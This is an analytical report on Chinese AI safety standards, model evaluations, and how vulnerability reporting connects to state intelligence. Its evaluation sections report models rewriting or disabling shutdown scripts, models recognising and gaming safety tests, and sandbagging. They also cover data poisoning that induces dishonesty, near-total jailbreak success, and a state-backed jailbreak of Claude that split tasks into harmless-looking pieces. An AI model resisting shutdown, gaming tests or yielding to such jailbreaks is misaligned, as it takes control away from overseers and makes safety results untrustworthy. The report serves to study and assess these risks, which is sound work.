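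Before OpenClaw became popular, Chinese drafters were already preparing a national standard on agent security and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. Thirteen Chinese companies had also signed commitments on agent safety in early February. OpenClaw's sudden popularity probably sped up this work, and it gave the drafters examples that officials could easily understand.

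By September, version 3.0 of the framework included a section on agents, which covers identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. The last three topics closely match parts of the spring report, and a direct link is likely because TC260 produced both documents. A link between the university papers and the report is only plausible.

GB/T 45654 came out 14 months after the technical document that TC260 based it on. At the same pace, the general standard for agents would appear in mid-2027. Its preface will show whether Tsinghua, Ant Group, CAICT and the Beijing institute helped write it. An analyst who saves the published drafts and compares their wording with the OpenClaw papers will have a better chance of learning what, if anything, those researchers contributed.

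## How Chinese models are evaluated and what the results show

More organisations test Chinese language models now than in 2024, but most of the testing is voluntary and developers rarely publish results. The published tests suggest that the newest models are safer than their predecessors, but that determined attackers can still bypass their safeguards. Chinese academics have developed many of the testing methods and do some of the testing. There is much less evidence that their research has made the released models safer.

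### Who tests, and with what authority

The main compulsory test is the security assessment for the filing, which providers can carry out themselves under the TC260 requirements. The CAC can check the results, but it publishes only the names of the services it accepts. Since 15 July 2026, platforms that host companion chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users have also had to submit a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

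Neither duty amounts to regular red-teaming. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, pointed out that China's rules for frontier AI don't require developers to attack their own models regularly, and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government." Her criticism comes from inside the system, as her university helped draft GB/T 45654. The filing also covers only services offered to the public, not models that a company uses internally.

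Several other bodies run their own tests. They include the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which works under the industry ministry, and Fangcun AI in Beijing, which describes itself as an independent third-party safety organisation.

| Tester | Authority | What it publishes | Academic methods or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers, with checks by the CAC | Legal duty before a public launch | Names of filed services, no scores | Eight universities helped draft the standard |
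| CAICT | Ministry think tank, but companies volunteer | Ratings and averages, mostly without models' names | Prompt injection and other known attacks |
| The ministry's research centre | Ministry project, begun in July 2026 | A call for partners | Outside experts, whom it is recruiting |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None over developers | Methods and results | Its own researchers and university partners |
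| Concordia AI | None over developers | Regular reports on risk trends | Published benchmarks and red-teaming |
| Fangcun AI | None over developers | Results for a named model | Core members from Tsinghua |

In a public crowd test, an organiser invites outsiders, who may include students and professional security researchers, to attack live products for a limited time. Participants can find unusual attacks that no benchmark contains, but the result is usually a count of flaws, not a rate. Suppose 500 people find 60 flaws in one chatbot and 20 people find 15 in another. The second chatbot has fewer known flaws but may well be the weaker product, because its testers found about six times as many per person. An analyst therefore needs the number of participants, the hours they spent and the rule for counting duplicates before comparing two products. A crowd test also shows little about safety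 if the organiser rewards only ordinary software bugs, such as a login page that exposes user data.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and still maintains it. Of the three Chinese safety benchmarks Ding checked in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, only CAICT's had regular updates. An industry alliance helps CAICT recruit companies. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, with certificates and publicity to follow. The products to be tested included smartphones with AI features and the platforms on which developers build models. Companies that expect to do badly can stay away, so good results may reflect which companies entered more than the state of the industry.

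CAICT's most useful results concern 15 open models that write code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", apparently the safest category. AI Safety in China gives the main figures.

| What CAICT measured | Result |
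|---|---|
| Attempts in which a non-expert got working attack code | 32.7% |
| Outputs that could do real harm without any changes | 9.5% |
| Refusals under advanced prompt attacks | Below 40% |
| Malicious rewriting tasks that the models resisted | 53.7% |

If the first two figures share a denominator, about 29% of the working attack code needed no changes. A model that doesn't refuse may still write code that fails, so the third figure, a refusal rate below 40%, does not mean an attack success rate above 60%.

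Because Alibaba supplied 60% of the models, the averages mostly reflect one company's products. According to Ding, CAICT also withholds the model names for most of its results. Buyers who know only that two of the 15 models are high risk can't avoid those two, and their developers face less pressure to fix them. The ratings date from July 2025, so they are now better evidence of CAICT's testing methods than of how current models behave.

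ChinAI reports that in another CAICT test, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, and their rates varied widely. Models can hallucinate without being attacked, but hallucination can still fall under the national standard's risk of unreliable answers in sensitive services. The rate depends heavily on the questions, since models will make up more answers about obscure poets than about capital cities.

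CAICT's first benchmark included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but a May 2025 update reported only on hallucination. Ding first concluded that the scope was shrinking, then corrected himself when he found the coding tests elsewhere. CAICT scatters its results across reports and announcements, so a subject's absence from one update is weak evidence that it has stopped testing that subject.

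The "200% surge" in harmful output mentioned earlier is the most quotable result but the least informative. It came from CAICT's report on a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. A 200% increase means the rate tripled, so it must have started at or below 33%. Without the starting rate or the model's name, outsiders can't interpret the result or repeat the test.

CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes that DeepSeek's R1 wrote out before its answers. A guardrail that checks only final answers would miss this content, which matters if a service shows users the reasoning.

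### The industry ministry's new benchmark

In July 2026 the ministry's research centre began recruiting companies and experts to build a second benchmark. The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform for compliance. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories.

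GB/T 45654 also has 31 risks in five groups, and the centre almost certainly borrowed that list. The centre's benchmark adds methods that the national standard's scored tests don't require, including fuzzing (sending a model large numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks it), stress tests and measures against jailbreaks. If officials asked for the new benchmark's results at filing, they would close the largest gap in the current procedure without rewriting the list of risks.

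Chen reports no plan to do that. None of the six dimensions specifically covers weapons or loss of control, though the robustness dimension could include some of the same attacks. The project also overlaps with CAICT's benchmark, which belongs to the same ministry. If a model received two official scores, the company could advertise the better one.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Frontier AI Risk Monitor

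Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for the severe risks that the filing leaves out. Its framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger protection and a controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further. In the first round, in 2025, every model tested was below the red lines. AI45Lab, the laboratory's project site, lists areas including self-replication, fraud by groups of agents and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

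The laboratory's later work used 17 complex hacking scenarios from PACEbench, which it built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The laboratory also found that contaminating as little as 1% to 5% of a model's data could make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A developer could respond to that result by checking fine-tuning data more carefully.

The finding that "no model crossed a red line" is harder to use because the laboratory chose both the lines and the tests, and any model would pass if the lines were set high enough. An analyst should quote the underlying score and the threshold together. The laboratory also cannot make another developer pause at a yellow line.

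Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks models over time and began with 15 developers from several countries and four areas of risk. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 on a measure of safeguards and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families, both American, stayed above 80 in every test. No Chinese family did, and neither did any other American one. On MASK, a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

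In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A model can pose more risk than its predecessor even if its safeguards are better. A simplified index might multiply a model's dangerous ability by the share of harmful requests it fulfils. A model with an ability of 20 that fulfils half of them would score 10. A successor with an ability of 60 that fulfils only 30% would score 18. The score rises despite the better safeguards because ability has tripled.

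The August figures need checking before being cited as a trend, because Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and new tests can change an index even when the models stay the same. Comparing the same older models' scores under both versions would show how much of the rise came from the new tests.

### DeepSeek under outside test

Outside evaluators have examined DeepSeek's V4 models at least three times in 2026, not counting government evaluations. The results depended heavily on the version and the setting.

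FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

DeepSeek later commissioned Concordia AI to test the August version of its model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and compares the August version with the April version and three rival models. Concordia designed the tests, ran them through the model's public interface and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

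Concordia found that the model was less capable of harm than the leading open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit a software flaw but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people solve problems in laboratory work. Its safety had improved substantially since April.

The model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreaks that adapted to its replies. Guardrails, which filter around the model, restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The two ranges can't be subtracted from each other, because the area with the largest fall may not be the one with the smallest gain. Still, the guardrails clearly provide much of the protection, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. UK AISI, the British government's AI security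 institute, notes that a developer can never recall an open model or monitor how people use private copies.

Concordia also gave the model chances to avoid being shut down. Without guardrails it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases, and with them in 12%. Fangcun AI found similar behavior in a smaller related model, V4.1 Flash, which disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near. When Fangcun's testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the figure dropped to 2%. The size of this drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, and less to keep itself running, which matters for choosing a remedy.

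The Fangcun study included 34 evaluations, and AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes it as an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access. Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but V4.1 Flash was released on 17 October, so the earliest tests presumably covered older versions. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, so a year-long academic study would have missed the period of fastest adoption.

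Both groups warned that the models often recognised the tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose from near zero in Chinese models to almost American levels within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to the company Neo Research, which tested Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others. V4 Pro's written reasoning described one scenario as probably fictional.

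Results are less certain when a model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion can make it look either safer or more dangerous. It may behave well because it expects to be graded, or sabotage a shutdown because it takes the scenario for a story in which nobody gets hurt. Testers can separate the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test from the rest and report a rate for each group, although a model may notice a test without writing that down.

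### American and British government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, regularly tests Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. This gap measures ability, so the model's safeguards could still be better or worse than those of the leading models.

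In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The test used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target, the most serious result, on 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Kimi K3 got about halfway through a separate simulated attack on a network.

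With no successes in 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/41} \approx 0.07$$

The gap between the countries' models is far too large to be due to chance. Its exact size is less certain, particularly if the figure of 20 counts every task that at least one of several American models solved, since several models have more chances to solve a task than one does.

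NIST describes the results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks, which was limited by how testers had to host Kimi K3. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full capabilities. The test therefore shows which models could be most dangerous without safeguards, but doesn't measure which are easiest to misuse as sold. Criminals can remove the safeguards from their own copies of Kimi K3 but can't switch them off on a closed American service.

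American testers also work for a government that is competing with China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and recommends building an American alternative. It warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. American models could do the same, and no number of passed tests would disprove such a warning. National interest can also push results in different directions, since officials can use weak scores to show that America leads and alarming ones to argue for restrictions.

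What counts as a failure on political content can depend on the tester's country. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the dangers to American users and national security. By contrast, *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, points out that Chinese standards classify departures from approved political narratives as a content risk.

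CAISI and Concordia have conflicting interests but reached similar findings on dangerous capabilities, which makes those findings easier to believe. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro well behind the best American models, and Concordia, a Chinese organisation paid by DeepSeek, reached a similar conclusion about the August version. DeepSeek might have wanted a finding that its model was safe, but it had no obvious reason to want a finding that the model was weaker than its competitors.

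### What developers disclose

SemiAnalysis, an American research company, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), nine of which had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For the other 13, the developers presumably wrote something about safety but gave no result that matched a particular model.

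The count probably makes the gap look wider than it is for the models that matter most. The nine companies made 857 releases, an average of 95 each, so the list must include many minor variants. If a developer releases a model in ten sizes and tests only the largest, it is counted as testing 10% of its releases, even though it has tested its most capable version. Weighting releases by use, or counting only each company's best model each year, would be more useful. The count also starts in 2021, before most companies anywhere published safety results for language models.

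Developers must assess a model before filing a public service, so many of the 813 were probably tested privately even if no results were disclosed. Users and outside researchers can't see what those tests covered or how the models performed. The low number of results at launch is the more serious failing, because a company can fix a closed service later but can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

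The figure also has no American equivalent, so it doesn't show by itself that Chinese developers are more secretive than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a partial comparison. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and that the American company xAI and the French company Mistral didn't either. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public material, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will get a poor grade. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on AI risk.

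### Judging a published result

An analyst can learn most of what a test is worth by asking six questions.

1. Which version did the testers use? The answer should include the date, the settings and whether guardrails were on. FAR.AI's figures from May are no guide to the version that Concordia tested in the autumn, and a result for DeepSeek's guarded service doesn't describe the downloaded weights.
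2. How hard did they attack? Plain questions usually give the lowest failure rate, known jailbreaks a higher one and adaptive attacks the highest. A report that gives only the first has measured good manners.
3. Who or what judged the replies? The best reports have people mark a sample again and say how often they agreed with the automated judge. They also print the definition of harm, since political speech can count either way.
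4. How many different questions did they ask? For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and three with 1,000. As with JailBench, the same questions in new disguises don't count as new questions.
5. Who paid, and who could stop publication? DeepSeek paid Concordia, yet the terms gave it no control over the findings. A company could still commission several tests and publicise the kindest, so it helps to know whether the contract promised publication before anyone saw the results.
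6. What would have happened if the model had failed? A poor filing assessment can delay a launch. A poor score from an outside laboratory costs the developer some embarrassment, and an anonymous one from CAICT may not cost it even that.

Published reports leave out the sixth question most often. It affects the other five, because the more a company stands to lose, the more reason it has to train its model on the test. CAICT and TC260 could reduce this problem by keeping some test questions secret and replacing them often. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that AI was becoming harder to test and that defences were still at an exploratory stage.

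### Does strong research lead to safer releases?

Chinese models seem to have become safer in some respects during 2026. Concordia found a substantial improvement between two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fangcun found V4.1 Flash better than earlier V4 models in tests involving blackmail and dangerous tools, and the Monitor reported better safeguards against misuse in the spring. These findings are only partly independent, since Concordia produced two of them and two concern DeepSeek, but they still make it hard to argue that companies are ignoring safety.

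There are also signs of change in how companies release models. AI Safety in China reported in September and October that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for offensive hacking. DeepSeek also chose to pay for a test it couldn't veto, which the filing doesn't require. But by the time Concordia's results appeared, DeepSeek had already released V4.1 Flash. If the number 0813 stands for 13 August, the results came 15 weeks after the version they describe.

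It is much harder to establish whether university research caused any of this. A developer can learn about a weakness from a Chinese paper, a foreign one, its own logs or a customer complaint, and will rarely say which. The academic contribution is clearest in testing. Researchers invented the shutdown scenarios and adaptive jailbreaks that Concordia and Fangcun used to find problems the official assessment would have missed. Finding a fault makes a repair possible, but the developer still has to decide that the repair is worth making.

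Developers often have reason to delay training their models against known jailbreaks. The training takes staff and computing time, and it may make the model refuse more harmless questions. No Chinese rule sets a maximum attack success rate. Developers who publish weights have even less to gain from some defences, because users can remove those defences. In one small example, a jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro after a change of model, although DeepSeek needed no new research to find it.

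Strong research probably makes releases somewhat safer, but slowly, and mostly through outside tests that name the model. The number of defence papers is a poor predictor of how the next chatbot will behave. An analyst could measure the connection by collecting about 20 jailbreaks published by Chinese universities and running them on each major release six months later. If 15 still work on one release and five on the next, the developer is fixing known weaknesses, even if it doesn't disclose the fixes. Running the same test on American models, with the same judge, would show whether the delay is specific to Chinese developers or common across the industry.

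## Military and intelligence uses of attack research

China's civilian intelligence agency reportedly runs a national database of software flaws, which since April 2026 has had a branch for flaws in AI systems. There is no publicly documented case of Chinese soldiers or spies using a university's jailbreak paper in an operation. A university's name is weak evidence of whether its research serves military or intelligence purposes. Beihang University, for example, has close military ties but also helped write the national standard for chatbots.

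### Judging a finding, a group or a channel

People can use the same attack to repair a model or exploit one. For example, the bookshop can train its chatbot to resist the butler prompt, but a prankster can still try that prompt on every other bookshop's chatbot.

To work on closed foreign models, an attack must not require the model's weights, which outsiders don't have. The attack using altered pictures from RealAI and Tsinghua transferred to Google's Bard. But the pictures fooled Baidu's ERNIE Bot far more often, which made the attack a more urgent problem for Baidu.

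Released code helps developers test for a weakness and amateurs exploit it. It is less useful to an intelligence service, because the target can read the same paper. A service would rather keep a good attack secret, so published papers are a biased sample of the attacks a state might hold.

If a government that employs hackers learns of a flaw before the developer does, the hackers have time to break in before it is repaired. Papers often record in an ethics statement that the developer was notified first. A missing statement is weak evidence of bad intent, since researchers everywhere sometimes skip this step.

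| Subject | Suggests defence | Suggests attack | Proves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding | Comes with a fix, and the developer heard first | Works on closed foreign models, and the developer never heard | The word "attack" in the title |
| A group | Contracts to test domestic products | A contract or patent for attacking foreign AI systems | The university's name |
| A channel | Reports reach the developer and lead to patches | Hackers' employers see reports early, and publication is delayed | State ownership |

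A paper on hijacking foreign AI agents deserves more attention than one on another chatbot jailbreak. A state that wants help writing malware seldom needs a jailbreak, because it can download an open model and retrain it until it stops refusing. Prompt injection is more useful to a spy because it can make an AI agent inside another organisation act against its owner.

### The 48-hour rule

China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, list them among the country's current cybersecurity rules. Product providers must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. According to SESEC, the report must name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical features, harm and reach.

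*Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), explains that researchers can't publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Researchers also can't exaggerate a flaw's severity or release code that shows how to exploit it.

Accounts differ on whether outside researchers must report the flaws they find. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes a duty to report all flaws, but the text in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* only "encourages" outsiders to tell the provider. The difference may be small in practice, because a provider that hears of a flaw has two days to tell the ministry. Outsiders also have reason to be careful. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported a flaw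 in Log4j, a widely used program that Alibaba didn't make.

Early notice of a software flaw is valuable only until the flaw is patched. Cary and Del Rosso cite a figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, mostly for flaws registered through the American system. A government that learned of a flaw on the second day would have about a week before the patch. Weaknesses in language models can last much longer, since a developer usually has to retrain the model or add a filter and may not fully succeed.

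### Whether the rules cover language models

The lawyers Duan and Xie say the rules cover hardware and software. The rules therefore almost certainly apply to the programs around a model, including agents such as OpenClaw. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* notes that they also bind "network operators", a very broad class that would include most AI companies.

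It is less clear whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability" under these rules. The drafters had in mind a flaw in a particular version of a product, which its maker can patch. A jailbreak may work on ten models from six companies, none of which has a patch. Chinese researchers publish attacks that still work, such as those in JailBench and *SkillJect*. Publishing these before a fix could break the rules if regulators treated them as vulnerabilities, so regulators either don't treat them that way or aren't enforcing the ban.

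That could change. In 2023 Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry's reporting platform, NVDB, had five specialised databases, none of them for AI. By August 2026 the platform covered AI products, according to a security company's notice, *聚铭网络成功入选工信部NVDB通用网络产品安全漏洞专业库技术支撑单位* (2026). The security company 360 uses "vulnerability" broadly, and its report on large-model vulnerabilities includes data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial attacks. The best document to look for would be the ministry's reporting form for AI products, because its list of flaw types would show whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities.

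### Who sees the reports

The industry ministry must pass reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT, the emergency response centre. CNCERT runs its own database and shares data with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies attack and defence.

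There is a documented path from the compulsory reports to an intelligence office, but no public record of how many reports reach it or how quickly. The reports probably also have some defensive benefit, because a security company that learns of a flaw early can write rules to detect attacks before the patch is ready.

A separate national database, CNNVD, relies on voluntary partners. Cary and Del Rosso say the MSS runs it. By 2023 it had 151 partner companies, up from 15 in 2016. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that these companies employ at least 1,190 people to find software flaws and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These figures are sums of the minimums in the membership rules, not counts of what the companies delivered, so they would be too high if some companies missed their quotas.

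The best evidence that CNNVD has served attackers is a 2017 analysis by Recorded Future, which found signs that the database delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers used them. CNNVD later removed its historical data. The delays are hard to explain as ordinary slowness, though the evidence is statistical and does not include a document ordering them.

In April 2026 CNNVD launched the National AI Security Vulnerability Database, the most direct known link between AI flaws and the intelligence agency. It named its first support companies in September. One was Venustech, whose statement lists its work as reporting, verifying and assessing AI flaws and handling emergencies. Another was 360, according to Sina Finance's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026). Neither announcement gives an example of a flaw, so it's unclear from them whether the database accepts jailbreaks.

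CNNVD also issues public warnings. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes its early April bulletin on a surge of AI-related flaws found over ten days in March. CNNVD probably serves both defence and attack.

AI developers could greatly increase the supply of software flaws. Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 flaws in other people's software, only 53 of which have been disclosed. It lists 107 as critical, about three-quarters of the yearly minimum that Cary and Del Rosso calculated for all 151 companies, although the ledger may cover a different period and use a different severity scale. Several disclosed entries have CNNVD numbers, including flaws in Apple's Safari and FreeBSD. A CNNVD number doesn't prove that the MSS saw a flaw early, since CNNVD also lists flaws that are already public.

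The state is also organising private services that collect reports of security flaws. Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's platform and 18 of these services signed a code of conduct in November 2026. Two of the signatories, Butian and Vulbox, were already passing reports to CNCERT's database in 2023.

### The Security Evaluation Center

CNITSEC, the security evaluation centre, publishes the membership guide for CNNVD, so its role in the database is officially documented. The evidence for its tie to the MSS comes from outside research. Kozy (2022), a former FBI and CrowdStrike employee, testified to a US congressional commission that CNITSEC is the ministry's 13th Bureau. Cary and Del Rosso say the same bureau oversees CNNVD.

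These accounts aren't fully independent, because Cary and Del Rosso cite Kozy. But Joske and Jeon also traced the centre to the ministry. The attribution is strong enough to use if the analyst presents it as reported and remembers that the bureau's number has since changed.

The tie is more relevant to flaws that companies send to CNNVD than to CNITSEC's other work. The centre also has a vice-chair on TC260's AI group, which gives it influence over standards but not automatic access to unpublished attacks.

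### Universities with defence roles

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) belongs to the Chinese military. Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology are civilian universities under the industry ministry. Both are among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing roles in weapons research and training.

NUDT has the clearest record in automated hacking. In 2017 it won China's first Robot Hacking Games, a contest for programs that find, exploit and patch software flaws. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* reports that the military began managing its own contests two years later, and that a laboratory under the military's equipment department had hosted one by 2021. These programs attack ordinary software, so the contests are evidence of military interest in automated hacking, but not of work against language models.

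Beihang researches image-and-text attacks and deception. It has also filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions about small, slow, low-flying threats, according to Remler (2026) in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The patents don't involve attacking a language model. An army that relied on such a system would want it to resist manipulation, and Beihang's security researchers could help, but nothing public connects them to the patents.

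It is unclear how much Harbin and NUDT publish on attacking or protecting language models. An analyst could find out by repeating the earlier search for attack and defence papers with each university's name as a filter, and could then check the papers' acknowledgements for military funders. Neither university helped draft GB/T 45654.

The label "defence university" can also leave out universities with reported military ties. Shanghai Jiao Tong isn't one of the Seven Sons, but Cary and Del Rosso tie its cybersecurity school to military hacking campaigns. The unit that runs the university's flaw database for higher education also teaches "secrets theft and anti-secrets theft" to government and defence workers. The university's language model safety groups are separate, and there is no public evidence that they take part in this work.

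Most evidence of military demand is about using models. Remler cites CSET's analysis of procurement records, which found growing adoption of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, in some cases for intelligence work. Companies without declared state ownership made up 70% of the organisations that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The purchase of chatbots implies a need to protect them, but it isn't evidence that anyone bought jailbreaks.

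In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He also called for a system to control AI risks (China Daily, 2026, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*). This concern gives his ministry a defensive reason to study how people misuse those models, and it could use what it learned for attack.

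### The American case and the reply

Remler argues that the main danger lies in the political system around Chinese AI. The 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the policy of military-civil fusion aims to give the armed forces access to civilian technology. The 2021 rules give the intelligence services early knowledge of flaws, so they could exploit weaknesses that foreign users of Chinese models don't know about. American government testers have found weaknesses in Chinese models, with agents built on DeepSeek 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

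*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the US congressional commission USCC, found that China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws in ordinary software that have been reported to the government. It also found that the military could mobilise militias that include academics.

Remler makes a strong case about what the state could demand, but a weaker one about what it has done with research on language models. He doesn't discuss university papers on jailbreaks. He also accepts that practical obstacles slow military adoption, and that outsiders probably can't assess the military's use of advanced models without classified information. DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking also exposes Chinese users, and any foreign intelligence service can exploit it.

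Defenders of the research reply that most of it is open and that Western groups publish the same kind. In 2023, for example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their partners released code for a jailbreak developed on open models that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They told the developers before releasing it. Some readers would have called the same paper a weapon if it had come from Beihang University.

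Research and the state are also closely tied in the United States. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid universities and companies to study attacks on AI models and defences against them. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) asks whether the United States has enough undisclosed flaws for the offensive operations it wants to run. Remler notes that American forces reportedly used Claude to help choose targets in Iran in 2026. He also recommends a classified programme at national laboratories to attack Chinese models, which a Chinese analyst could fairly describe in the same terms Remler uses for China's efforts.

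The reply convincingly answers anyone who infers hostile intent from a published paper or an affiliation, but it doesn't answer the complaint about compulsory reporting. American researchers can usually choose whom to tell about a flaw, and the government reviews the flaws it holds through a process that generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future. Outsiders can't check how officials decide in a particular case, but the government has no general power to make every company report its flaws within two days. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to improve the tracking of AI security incidents, shows that American lawmakers also want better information.

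### Evidence of operational use

The evidence is strongest for ordinary software. In leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, staff discuss a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. DeSombre Bernsen, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hackers were using a larger number of previously unknown flaws and called the 2021 rules a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data.

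For language models, the clearest case is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers whom Anthropic judged to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude, a closed American model, to automate most of an espionage operation. They jailbroke it by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company. Such tricks were already widely known, and nothing connects them to a Chinese university.

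Other cases involve using models rather than breaking their safeguards. Leaked documents describe GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients, using DeepSeek to profile people and run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. American developers have also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on their models' outputs without permission. Such training targets foreign models, but its purpose is commercial, and it depends more on collecting many answers than on getting forbidden ones.

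Much better evidence of military use would include a tender for attacks on a named foreign model, a leaked contract with a university group, or an intrusion that used an unusual prompt injection before the paper describing it came out. The intrusion would need careful dating, because hackers can read a preprint on the day it appears.

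## What can be shared in international safety cooperation

Chinese and foreign institutions could exchange definitions, incident reports and many test methods now at fairly low risk. Unpublished attacks and tests of closed models are harder to share, because a partner could misuse them or learn trade secrets. In 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not announced any joint model tests, and there is no clear evidence that the round of talks due by November took place.

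### The risks of working with a rival

Governments have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about American weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that a country with a technological lead can gain by making its rival safer.

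They ask whether any joint project on AI safety could push forward the most advanced AI everywhere or help the rival catch up. They also ask whether it could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

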